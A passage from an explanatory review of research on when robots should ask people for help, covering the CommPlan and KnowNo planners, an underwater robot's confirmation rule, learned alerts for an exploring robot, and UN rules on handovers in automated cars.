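| Hand-crafted rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than either alternative. The differences in time were not statistically significant (p-value = 0.11). Participants' ratings of the collaboration did not differ significantly either, and Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed a difference of a few seconds.

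The score counted time and safety but deducted nothing for messages. With the minimum deduction of 1 point per message, CommPlan's 5.4 messages would reduce its 56-point lead over the silent robot by only 5.4 points.

In this experiment, the hand-crafted policy sent fewer messages than CommPlan and still had the worst average score, so the difference must lie in which messages the robot sent and when. CommPlan was not perfect at choosing them, and in one recorded trial it announced the same intention twice. *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, a news article from the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, nevertheless presents the result partly as a cure for robots that talk too much, and quotes Li comparing many hand-crafted policies to "a co-worker who keeps bugging you on Slack".

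The experiment supports planning messages and movements together, but only for a short task in a kitchen that did not change. It compared CommPlan with one set of rules, and a better set might have performed as well as CommPlan. The planner relied on a model of how three people had behaved. If a new layout or recipe changed people's habits, the model's predictions could be wrong, and so could the planner's estimate of what a question was worth.

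In a user study in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), people worked with an AI agent that never communicated, always communicated, or chose when to communicate. The silent agent needed substantially more steps because the partners did not share information, and the constantly communicating agent added steps by interrupting the work. The selective agent completed tasks more efficiently than either, and people trusted it significantly more than the silent one.

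A simpler rule can keep CommPlan's idea of an interruption penalty that falls with time, without planning every future message. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes such a rule for the kitchen robot that asks whether a dish should be warm or chilled. The robot measures its uncertainty about the person's goal by entropy, as FIPER does for planned actions. It asks when the entropy exceeds the current penalty for interrupting, and picks the question it expects to reduce the entropy most. Over 967 simulated cooking sessions, it asked about 1.9 questions per session. With the smaller of two language models, asking questions raised the share of steps at which the robot had the right goal from 57.5% to 75.2% and cut its average number of mistakes from 4.9 to 4.1.

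This rule ignores how bad a mistake would be. A robot can be as uncertain between two garnishes as between a dish with nuts and one without, and the rule would make it equally ready to ask in both cases, even if the person has a nut allergy. The ask-or-act threshold separates the two cases because it accounts for that harm. The tests also assumed that the person's goal stayed the same throughout the meal.

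### Costs that are hard to state

Pathak and Krishna chose their costs themselves, and so did Unhelkar and colleagues, who found costs harder to set as they gave the robot more possible messages. The costs also fall on different people. A needless question takes some of the operator's attention, while a wrong repair may harm a patient or delay a customer. Adding these costs together requires a judgement about how much each person's time and safety should count, which cannot be derived from the formula.

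Researchers can partly measure how disruptive a robot's questions are. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) studies the trade-off between what a robot learns from a teammate and how much it distracts them. The robot asked questions from 1.2 to 5 metres away, either at the start of a task or partway through. Its questions ranged from "what is your goal?" to whether the goal contained a square. Using a single figure for the disruption caused by any question ignores these differences in distance, timing and content.

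Timing affects the robot's work as well as the person it interrupts. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) reports a large user study in which the robot performed its task better when it chose moments at which people seemed interruptible. People kept up their performance on their own task despite interruptions, so measuring only their performance would have missed the benefit of good timing.

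The benefit of help to a robot is sometimes easier to measure than the burden on the person who gives it. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments from simulated exploration runs twice each, once with help from a simulated person and once without. With help, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average, although the simulated people always responded immediately. To set a threshold for asking, a designer would still have to decide how much extra explored area justifies interrupting an operator.

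The formula also assumes the robot knows what result the person wants. If the robot is unsure, it has a separate reason to defer, which a later section covers.

### People who stop helping

The calculation above assumes that the person always replies, and CommPlan assumes a reply nine times out of ten. Bystanders may be much less willing. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), 140 people did office jobs in an online game while a lost delivery robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. People led the robot to the right room after 29.3% of the 1,260 requests, declined 21.3% and ignored 45.3%.

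If a person helps correctly 29% of the time and otherwise gives no help, asking is worth at most 2.9 in the units above. If the interruption counts as a loss of 3, the robot should never ask, however poor its own diagnosis. This comparison is rough, because leading a robot to a room is more work than answering a question, and an ignored request probably disrupts a person less than one they think about. Still, the threshold depends on people's willingness to respond as much as on their knowledge.

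People in the game helped the robot less when they were busier. When they had free time, how often it had asked before made no significant difference, but the busier they were, the less they helped a robot that asked often. CommPlan's formula doesn't capture this gradual effect, because its penalty for asking returns to the minimum after three seconds, however many questions came before.

Nanavati and colleagues built these effects into a planner that also learns how helpful each person tends to be. It may ask someone it has little information about, partly to learn whether they are willing to help, and later leave that person alone when they are busy. In another study, it asked for help about 1.2 times less often than simpler planners and still received more help on average.

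### When the robot does not know how accurate it is

The threshold is useful only if p is accurate. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring p before deployment by staging failures of each type and counting how often the robot diagnoses them correctly. They staged 25 of each. A robot that was right in 15 of 25 would have a measured p of 0.60, just above the threshold, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.77. If the true accuracy is near the threshold, the error matters little, because acting and asking have almost the same cost there. If it is 0.41, the wrong choice adds about 1.5 to the cost each time.

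A change creates a bigger problem, because the old measurement may no longer apply. Pathak and Krishna advise measuring again whenever the AI model, the environment or the costs change, but a robot that faces a change mid-job cannot pause to stage 25 failures.

The robot can use an average value of p instead. Suppose its diagnosis is right 80% of the time if a change is harmless and 20% of the time if it is harmful. If both are equally likely, p averages 0.5. Acting then costs 6.0 and asking costs 5.25, so the robot should ask. With the original costs, asking is better whenever the chance of a harmful change is above about 35%, so an alarm can justify a question even if it is wrong more often than right.

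This answer still requires p, the probability that the change is harmful, and just after an unfamiliar change there may be no sound basis for estimating it. Economists call this ambiguity. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that under ambiguity the value of information can be negative, depending on the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity. Not knowing p therefore doesn't automatically make a question worthwhile.

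A cautious designer could compare the worst cases. If the robot's diagnosis is always wrong, the penalty is 11 for acting and 6 for asking, which favours asking. This assumes the person is still right 80% of the time, but a change can also affect the person's knowledge. When a hospital installs a new patient monitor, the nurse may read it no better than the robot does.

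## How do fixed rules for asking and reporting work, and do learned rules do better?

Many robots send a message whenever a trigger occurs, such as a certain number of seconds without movement. This rule is simpler than the ask-or-act threshold, which uses probabilities and penalties. A designer specifies the trigger for a fixed rule, while a program derives the trigger for a learned rule from records of earlier runs, including what happened when people stepped in to help.

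### Confirming a costly command

In *Reducing Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction* (2010), Sattar and Dudek describe a fixed rule for Aqua2, a swimming robot that works alongside a diver. The diver gives commands by holding printed markers up to the robot's camera. The robot may misread a marker, or the diver may show the wrong one. Some mistakes hardly matter, such as an unwanted photograph, but a wrong swimming time could take the robot out of sight. The robot therefore carries out a command it is unsure of if a mistake would do little harm, and asks for confirmation if a mistake could be serious.

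The rule has six steps:

1. The diver enters a program, which is a series of commands such as "forward, 9, left, 6", and ends it with "execute". The numbers set how long each movement lasts.
2. The robot estimates which program the diver most likely meant. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats the intended commands as hidden and the observed gestures as imperfect evidence of them. The model includes how often one command follows another and how often the robot confuses one gesture with another.
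3. The robot lists the other valid programs that could have produced the same gestures.
4. It simulates all these programs and adds up the cost of each. The cost depends on the total distance, the farthest and average distances from the diver, and the time taken.
5. It sets the threshold at the average cost of the programs.
6. If the most likely program exceeds the threshold, the robot asks the diver to confirm it. Otherwise it starts work.

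The diver's reply goes through the same steps, so the robot may ask again.

The published description of step 6 is inconsistent. Sattar and Dudek want the robot to ask more readily as cost and uncertainty rise, but they write that it compares the program's likelihood with the threshold, which is a cost. If it did that, the robot would be more likely to ask when it was more certain of the command. The rule makes sense if the robot compares costs, as in the following example.

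Suppose the robot cannot tell whether the diver's number was 3, 6 or 9. Each unit stands for three seconds of swimming, so the possible swims last 9, 18 or 27 seconds. If the robot weighs the readings by swimming time alone, the threshold is 18 seconds. When 27 seconds is the most likely reading, the robot asks before moving, but when 9 seconds is the most likely, it sets off at once. If the short reading is wrong, the robot stops too close to the diver, which is easy to correct.

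A threshold that depends on the alternatives rises when all of them are dangerous. If the possible swims take 90, 100 and 110 seconds, the threshold is 100, and the robot would start the 90-second swim without asking. A designer could prevent this by adding a fixed upper limit. The rule also ignores how much a question would burden the diver, so a diver struggling with an air supply gets as many questions as one with nothing to do.

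The rule works fairly well when the task changes, because the robot simulates every new program before starting it. A model trained on common programs also assigns a lower probability to an unusual one, which should make the robot more likely to ask. The rule works less well when the surroundings change, because a stronger current, for example, affects the decision only if someone has added it to the simulator.

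### Trials at a desk and underwater

Ten people tried the rule at a desk, drawing commands with a mouse. The 18 gestures differed only in direction, so mistakes were easy to make. Each person entered three set programs three times, for a total of 90 trials. One program included two 27-second swims and was meant to prompt a confirmation request, while the other two were undemanding enough to run without one. When people entered the programs correctly, the software responded as intended each time. Programming took about 50% longer when it involved confirmations.

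One participant made several mistakes in a program that should have taken the robot little effort to run. Two movements would have lasted 27 seconds instead of 18, and the robot would have tried to follow a target without first calibrating its tracker. When the software asked for confirmation, the participant noticed the mistakes and corrected them. The software then accepted the corrected program without asking again.

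The participants knew in advance whether to expect a request, so they could easily recognize a surprising one as a sign of error. A diver with a new job might not know what to expect, and might approve the wrong program out of habit. No robot moved in the desk trials. Sattar and Dudek conclude that the rule lowers the overall cost of the robot's actions, but they measured programming times, attempts and confirmation requests, not accidents or failed tasks. By design, the rule also lets through any mistake that results in a low-cost program.

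Divers then used the real robot in a pool and in a lake in Québec. It asked about three high-cost programs and carried out two low-cost ones immediately. The researchers collected no quantitative data underwater, but they found that a small display that acknowledged each symbol and a command for starting over were especially useful to divers busy with their equipment. The display lets a diver catch a misread symbol before the program is complete, without answering a question.

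### A handover rule in traffic law

Carmakers must follow a fixed rule about when an automated car has to ask for help. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car controls its own steering and speed for long periods. The driver can switch it on only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h. The version described here, which took effect in January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes on its own when it makes an emergency stop for an unresponsive driver.

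The regulation calls a request to take control a "transition demand". The table lists the main triggers.

| What happens | When the car must make the demand |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough to stop before it if the driver does not respond |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | When the car detects it |
| A fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
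| The driver leaves the seat | After more than one second |
| The driver unbuckles the seat belt | Immediately |
| The driver seems unavailable | After no more than 15 seconds of warnings |
| The driver brakes, accelerates or signals a turn | Immediately, unless the input is too slight to be intentional |

Several of these triggers concern the driver. The car must keep checking for signs that the driver could take over, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two kinds of sign have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. The car can therefore detect that the driver has fallen asleep before it needs help. The exploring and delivery robots in earlier sections had no such check, so they detected that someone was not listening only when a request went unanswered.

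A transition demand begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The car also shuts off films, games and other activities on its screens. It keeps driving, although it may slow down. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include vibration, unless the car is standing still. To take over, a driver can hold the wheel while steering, braking or accelerating. Just holding the wheel is enough only if the car confirms that the driver is paying attention, for example from where they are looking.

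If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre". This must wait until ten seconds after the demand began, unless there is a severe fault, in which case it may start immediately. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, aiming to slow by no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane if it cannot change lanes. It stays there until someone drives it manually, and the driver cannot switch automated lane keeping back on until they restart the engine.

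These figures determine how early the car has to ask. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 m in ten seconds and needs another 163 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so it must alert the driver at least 524 m before a planned exit if it does not slow down during the demand. At 60 km/h, the distance is 201 m.

An unexpected obstacle may be much closer than that, so the regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a blocked lane by itself. If a collision is imminent and gentle braking cannot prevent it, the car must brake hard or steer away without waiting for the driver. The driver's answer determines who drives next, but the car must stay safe even if the driver doesn't answer.

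Even this rule leaves some of its triggers undefined. An inspector can time ten seconds, but the regulation does not state how much rain counts as bad weather. Manufacturers must declare which situations will trigger a transition demand and demonstrate the system to the organization that tests it for approval. The system may also rely on image recognition software trained on examples to detect those situations. A fixed rule can then fail for the same reason as a learned one, because the software does not recognize something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of roadworks.

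Checking the driver's gaze also has limits. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council argues that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and that eye tracking cannot detect this. Its criticism concerns systems that drivers must supervise constantly, but No. 157 also accepts gaze as evidence of attention.

### What the 2026 driving rules changed

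In June 2026 the UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations cover vehicles that can operate without a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. A car without a fallback user cannot hand control to anyone on board, so it has to reach a safe state by itself or get remote help.

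One of the new texts, UN Regulation No. 185, also takes a different approach to approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, includes a summary of the forum's March session. At that session, the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale. This gives manufacturers more freedom to decide when and how a car asks for help, but it also makes handovers harder to compare between cars.

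Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC asked for more explicit steps in September and October 2026, according to proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs. They want a car to strengthen its warnings if the user isn't responding as expected, and to shut off the entertainment it provides as soon as a handover begins. If the user still isn't ready when time runs out, the car should abandon the handover and bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for a safer state such as a stop. No. 157 already has similar requirements for lane keeping.

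The same group points out that No. 185 does not clearly define when a handover initiated by the car begins, and proposes that an early notice to get ready should not count as the start. A car could then warn its user several minutes before a difficult stretch of road without starting the time allowed for a takeover. The group also wants users to show they are ready by responding appropriately to the handover, not only by where they look. This would partly answer ETSC's objection about gaze.

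The United Kingdom's October paper distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the car keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person takes control. (A later section describes a form of remote confirmation used by Waymo's driverless taxis.) The paper suggests that new requirements may be needed for what a car does when expected remote help does not arrive. No. 157 covers this case for a driver on board with its ten-second limit, but an equivalent limit for remote staff would also have to allow for a lost connection or a queue.

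No. 157 is still being revised. In July 2026, *UN R157* (2026), a proposal from the motor industry associations OICA and CLEPA, set out further changes to the regulation's approval procedure.

### How a robot can learn when to alert its operator

No. 157 has to work for every driver, so it mostly doesn't account for whether a particular driver is likely to help. Jiang and colleagues tested a rule designed to predict this. Their robot explores unfamiliar ground while an operator supervises it on a map. The operator can help by placing a waypoint, a spot for the robot to head towards before it resumes exploring alone.

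Jiang and colleagues compared the learned rule with a fixed one that has two triggers. The robot sends a "stuck" alert if it moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, and an "inefficiency" alert if it explores nothing new for 10 seconds. The second alert catches a robot that keeps moving but only in circles. The team chose these thresholds by testing many combinations on simulated runs. The fixed rule cannot distinguish a robot about to free itself from one that needs help, or a problem that a waypoint would solve from one that it would not.

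The learned rule uses a neural network whose inputs cover the last 100 time steps and include the robot's speed, how much it has explored, the time since its last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. The network estimates the future value of sending an alert and of carrying on alone, and the robot picks the option with the higher estimate. The network also predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make by itself and how useful a person's help would be. These predictions do not trigger alerts directly, but learning to make them improves the value estimates.

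The network learned through offline reinforcement learning. It used recorded runs to look for the choices that would earn the most points, without trying new alerts on people. The table shows how the scoring worked.

| What happened | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot explored new ground during a time step | +1 |
| It explored nothing new | −1 |
| It sent an alert, a person stepped in, and the explored area grew | Between 6 and 11 |
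| It sent an alert and a person stepped in, but the area did not grow | −1 |
| It sent an alert, nobody stepped in, and it made progress anyway | −1 |
| It sent an alert, nobody stepped in, and it stayed stuck | +1 |

For successful help, the exact score depends on Δ, the increase in explored area:

points = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

If Δ is in square metres, a gain of 1 earns 8.3 points and a gain of 3 earns 10.5. Even a tiny gain earns about 6, so the score depends much more on whether the help is useful at all than on how useful it is.

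The scoring also leaves out some of the drawbacks discussed in the previous section. An alert that leads to successful help earns the same points whether the person was idle or doing something important, and even if the robot would have recovered by itself, although the paired replays described earlier suggest that much of the benefit was real. Because an unanswered alert from a stuck robot earns a point, the robot can't learn from the scoring to stop alerting someone who never responds.

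The training data came from 134 simulated runs through tunnels with narrow passages, junctions, dead ends and uneven ground. Jiang and colleagues added variety with simulated helpers modelled on 27 people who had supervised a robot in an earlier study. Recorded runs don't include the outcomes of choices that nobody made, so a network may overestimate the value of unfamiliar choices. To counter this, the training method lowers the estimated value of choices that appear rarely or never in the data.

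### Simulation results

Jiang and colleagues first compared the rules in 100 simulated runs, on maps that the network had not seen in training. Half the runs used simulated experts and half simulated novices. Besides the fixed rule, they tested two simpler ways to use the same data. One sent an alert whenever predicted progress without help was below 0.2 and the predicted usefulness of help was above 0.2. The other, a contextual bandit, chose the option that looked better at that moment without considering later steps.

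| Rule | Area with expert help | Area with novice help | Recovery time with expert help | Recovery time with novice help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 199.0 m² | 189.7 m² | 70.5 s | 100.6 s |
| Learned predictions with fixed cut-offs | 218.6 m² | 205.4 m² | 43.8 s | 63.5 s |
| Contextual bandit | 224.3 m² | 205.8 m² | 38.7 s | 56.7 s |
| Full learned rule | 232.0 m² | 217.0 m² | 29.1 s | 41.2 s |

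The full learned rule led to significantly more exploration than each alternative. But the simple cut-offs achieved more than half of its improvement over the fixed rule, with either kind of helper. Reinforcement learning without the two predictions led to 198.6 m² being explored with novice help, less than with the cut-offs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting whether help is needed and useful, and a designer can combine such predictions with a simple rule such as a cut-off.

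These tests probably favoured the learned rules, because the simulated helpers always responded at once and came from the same model that had supplied some of the training data.

### Results with a real robot

The field study described earlier used Boston Dynamics' Spot robot, and each of the 20 participants worked under all three conditions in random order. The table adds other measures to the results for area, alerts and workload.

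| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | None | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Rated usefulness of alerts | None | 5.21 | 5.29 |

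The learned rule did significantly better than the fixed one on area, number of alerts, success rate and workload. The difference in recovery time was just short of significant (p = 0.056). Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful.

Multiplying the average number of alerts by the average success rate gives a rough estimate of how many succeeded. By this estimate, the fixed rule produced about 8 successful and 9 unsuccessful alerts per session, while the learned rule produced about 7 successful and 4 unsuccessful ones. The learned rule mainly reduced unsuccessful alerts, which fits the lower workload. The robot also explored 82 m² more with the learned rule, despite slightly fewer successful alerts. Better timing could explain this, or operators may have given better help when they were interrupted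 less, but the study did not separate these causes.

Jiang and colleagues also report more explored area per alert with the learned rule, 73 m² compared with 50 m². This is weaker evidence because the measure divides the whole session's area by the number of alerts, so it would improve even if the robot dropped alerts at random and explored just as much.

The study provides some evidence that a learned rule can work outside its training environment. The network was trained in simulated tunnels and then worked outdoors without further training. It predicted an average usefulness of 0.63 for people's help, close to the measured value of 0.65. But the outdoor site posed similar problems, including narrow passages, obstacles and places where the robot kept going back and forth, so the results cannot show how the rule would handle a failure unlike any in the tunnels. The logs were also not detailed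 enough to compare types of failure.

The study recruited participants through a research institution and a university. Operators more experienced than most of them might notice a stuck robot without an alert, or might want more control over when the robot interrupts. The fixed rule could probably be improved. As described, it has no waiting period after an alert, whereas the learned rule accounts for the time since the last alert. A short waiting period might have removed some of the 17 alerts, but the study did not test one.

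### Predictable rules or adaptable ones

Participants mostly decided whether to intervene based on what they could see, such as a robot stopping, slowing down or returning to ground it had already covered. The fixed rule responds to much the same signs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this match with people's expectations may explain the fixed rule's slightly higher trust score, although the difference could be due to chance.

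A fixed rule also lets an operator infer something definite from silence. If the stuck alert is working and the operator has heard nothing, the robot has moved at least 4 cm within the last 12 seconds. Under the learned rule, silence means only that the network estimated a higher value for continuing. The robot may be doing well, or it may be stuck somewhere the network predicts a person would be of little help. An analysis of the alerts found that they were concentrated where predicted progress was low, and were more common there when predicted usefulness was high. This helps researchers understand the rule's general behaviour, but an operator cannot use it to determine why the robot is silent at a given moment.

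The learned rule has the advantage when the same outward sign can mean different things. A robot that stands still for 12 seconds may be planning its way out of a narrow passage or may have run out of options. A designer could write extra conditions for such cases but would have to anticipate them. Messages that suited the situation also did better in the shared kitchen experiment, but that experiment, like the field study with Spot, tested only one set of fixed rules.

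Both kinds of rule can fail when the task changes. Suppose an operator tells the exploring robot to stay by a cracked wall and photograph it. The fixed rule would soon trigger alerts, because the robot is standing still and exploring nothing new. The learned rule could make the same mistake, since its points also came from exploring new ground. A designer can quickly switch off the two fixed triggers, but the learned rule may need a new scoring system and new recordings of people helping with photography.

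A fixed rule can also work poorly when the surroundings change. A limit of 4 cm in 12 seconds may suit a robot on firm ground but cause constant alerts in deep mud. The operator would notice those alerts and could adjust the limit. A learned rule's failure may be harder to notice, because it may wrongly predict good progress on unfamiliar ground and send no alert.

A robot can use both fixed and learned rules. A lane-keeping car, for example, may combine a fixed seat-belt trigger with software that learned to recognize roadworks. An exploring robot could use the learned rule for ordinary alerts but also send one whenever it had been stuck for a full minute, regardless of the network's prediction. This backup would limit the operator's loss to a minute when the network failed to flag a stuck robot, without bringing back most of the needless alerts. Jiang and colleagues did not test this combination.

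Someone still has to choose the cut-offs for any such combination. Jiang and colleagues selected 0.2 for both predictions because it worked best on their validation runs. Designers of surprise-based triggers similarly choose how unusual an observation must be to set off the trigger. Neither choice guarantees a limit on how often the robot will fail to ask when it should. Conformal prediction, the subject of the next section, uses data to set the cut-off to meet a chosen error rate.

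## Can a robot guarantee that it asks often enough after a change?

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to robot planning with language models, in a system called KnowNo. The robot acts if the set contains one option and asks a person to choose if it contains several. The designer sets how often a wrong plan is acceptable, such as in 15% of tasks, and the method calculates how readily the robot must ask. The calculation assumes that new situations resemble old ones, which may no longer be true after a change.

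### How KnowNo sets its cut-off

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles the request in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option. (The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor measure, because it depends on the sentence's length.)
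3. The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks. The person picks the right option, describes the right action if the answer is E, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

The cut-off comes from a calibration set, a collection of example situations in which a person has marked the right option. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. The system sorts the N scores from lowest to highest. For an error allowance ε, q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

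With nine examples and an allowed error rate of 20%, the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If its confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal one and 0.10 for a third option, it keeps two options and asks. If the confidences are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps only one and acts.

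If a new situation comes from the same distribution as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places among theirs. There is therefore at least an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest score, in which case the right option is kept. This holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable, as it often is in current models. A poor model produces high calibration scores, which lower the cut-off, so the robot asks more questions.

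The robot will succeed as often as promised only if the person also answers correctly, the description of the scene is accurate, and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With about one in a hundred sets of nine examples, the robot would keep the right option in fewer than 46% of new situations. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, so that the chosen rate holds with 99% probability for the set they have. For a target of 85%, they calibrate for about 89%. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. A designer would have to repeat this labelling to recalibrate after a change.

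Longer tasks need a different score because the chance of a wrong choice grows with each step. A robot that chose correctly 95% of the time at each of ten independent steps would complete only about 60% of tasks without a wrong choice. KnowNo therefore scores each example task by its worst step, the one where the model had the least confidence in the right action. The resulting cut-off applies to the whole task.

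### How well KnowNo worked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation, where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions such as "a few blocks". They set a target success rate of 85% and ran 200 trials per method in each of three settings. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. At some success rates, it reduced the need for help by as much as 24% compared with a rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a set level.

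The researchers also tested real robots. One sorted toy food for a simulated person who preferred healthy items, using a language model that knew only some of that person's preferences. Another picked up and disposed of objects in an office kitchen. The researchers tuned the running-total rule to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation, so the main comparison is how often the robots asked under each rule.

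| Test | Rule | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, target 75% | Running total | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, target 75% | Never ask | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | Running total | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
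| Office kitchen, target 85% | Never ask | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its target for right plans in both tests, but it needed a lot of help, asking at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting test. The guarantee limits wrong choices but not the number of questions. In the kitchen test, the robot had a right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because it failed to carry out some of those plans. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures.

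The choice of language model mainly affected how many questions the robot asked. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. With that model, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks.

The error allowance also treats all mistakes as equally serious, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or a can in the wrong bin. The ask-or-act threshold described earlier, by contrast, depends on how serious each mistake would be and how burdensome each question would be.

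*CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions the robot asks by training the language model to account for the conformal cut-off. It still assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

### What a change does to the guarantee

Suppose a conventional oven replaces the microwave, so the metal bowl is now the right choice. The model still favours the plastic bowl, giving it a confidence of 0.80 and the metal one 0.15. Only the plastic bowl passes the cut-off of 0.3, so the robot puts it in the oven without asking. Before the change, the cut-off would exclude the right option in at most 20% of situations. The old calibration set doesn't guarantee any such limit in the new kitchen.

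A small change weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for a method that decides when to stop a long calculation. The guarantee drops by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. The same reasoning applies to KnowNo. If 30% of requests are now of a kind that never came up before and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.3, and a guarantee of 80% falls to 50%.

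A designer who can put an upper limit on the size of a change in advance can allow for it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does this by widening the prediction sets according to the largest expected shift. In the nine-example case, to keep 80% despite a distance of 0.1, the designer calibrates for 90%, so the ninth score sets the cut-off. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.1. The metal bowl stays in the set and the robot asks, but it will also ask more often when nothing has changed. To allow for a distance of 0.2, it would have to keep every option and ask every time.

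Another repair is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that this works when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not. It could help a robot that now gets more requests about cups than bowls, but not if the person made the same request as before and wanted something different.

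A change can also produce too many questions. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested conformal thresholds on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions directly into arm movements. They set the thresholds to miss at most 20% of the steps where the arm needed help. In familiar tasks, a threshold based on the entropy of the model's output met this target, catching 82% of those steps, but only 32% of its requests were necessary. INSIGHT, a small network trained on human-labelled steps, caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were necessary.

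The researchers then moved the objects and added unfamiliar ones. In one comparison, 45% of the conformal monitor's judgements were right and 45% of its requests for help were necessary. The two figures would match in this way if the monitor asked for help every time.

Some failure monitors use conformal prediction to limit false alarms instead of missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets thresholds this way for a two-armed robot, using only normal runs. According to the paper, the limit does not strictly hold once the surroundings, the operator's behaviour, the hardware or the sensors change.

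### Updating the threshold from feedback

A robot can also use a person's corrections to adjust its threshold during the job. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this, ConformalDAgger, in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. It builds on DAgger, in which an expert sometimes corrects the robot as it acts and the robot later retrains on the corrections.

In this case, the robot predicts a movement instead of choosing from a list, so its prediction set is a range of movements around the one it predicted. The range should contain the movement the expert would have made. If the range becomes too wide, the robot asks for help.

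The expert's action is visible only when the robot asks or the expert steps in, so Zhao and colleagues created an update rule called intermittent quantile tracking. Let q be the threshold that sets the width of the range. When the robot sees the expert's action, it applies this rule:

new q = old q + (γ/p) × (err − α)

Here, α is the error allowance, and err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the threshold moves, and p is the probability of receiving feedback at that moment. Without feedback, q stays the same.

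With α = 0.2, γ = 0.05 and constant feedback, each miss raises q by 0.04 and each success lowers it by 0.01. These changes balance when one action in five is a miss, which is the rate set by α. If feedback arrives only half the time, dividing by p = 0.5 doubles both adjustments to make up for those skipped when there is no feedback.

The same rule could update KnowNo's cut-off. In the oven example, q is 0.7 and must reach 0.85 for the metal bowl to stay among the robot's options. This takes four misses in a row if a person gives feedback every time. If a person gives feedback only half the time, it takes two reported misses, but the robot will miss about four times on average before a person has reported two.

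### When the expert changes strategy
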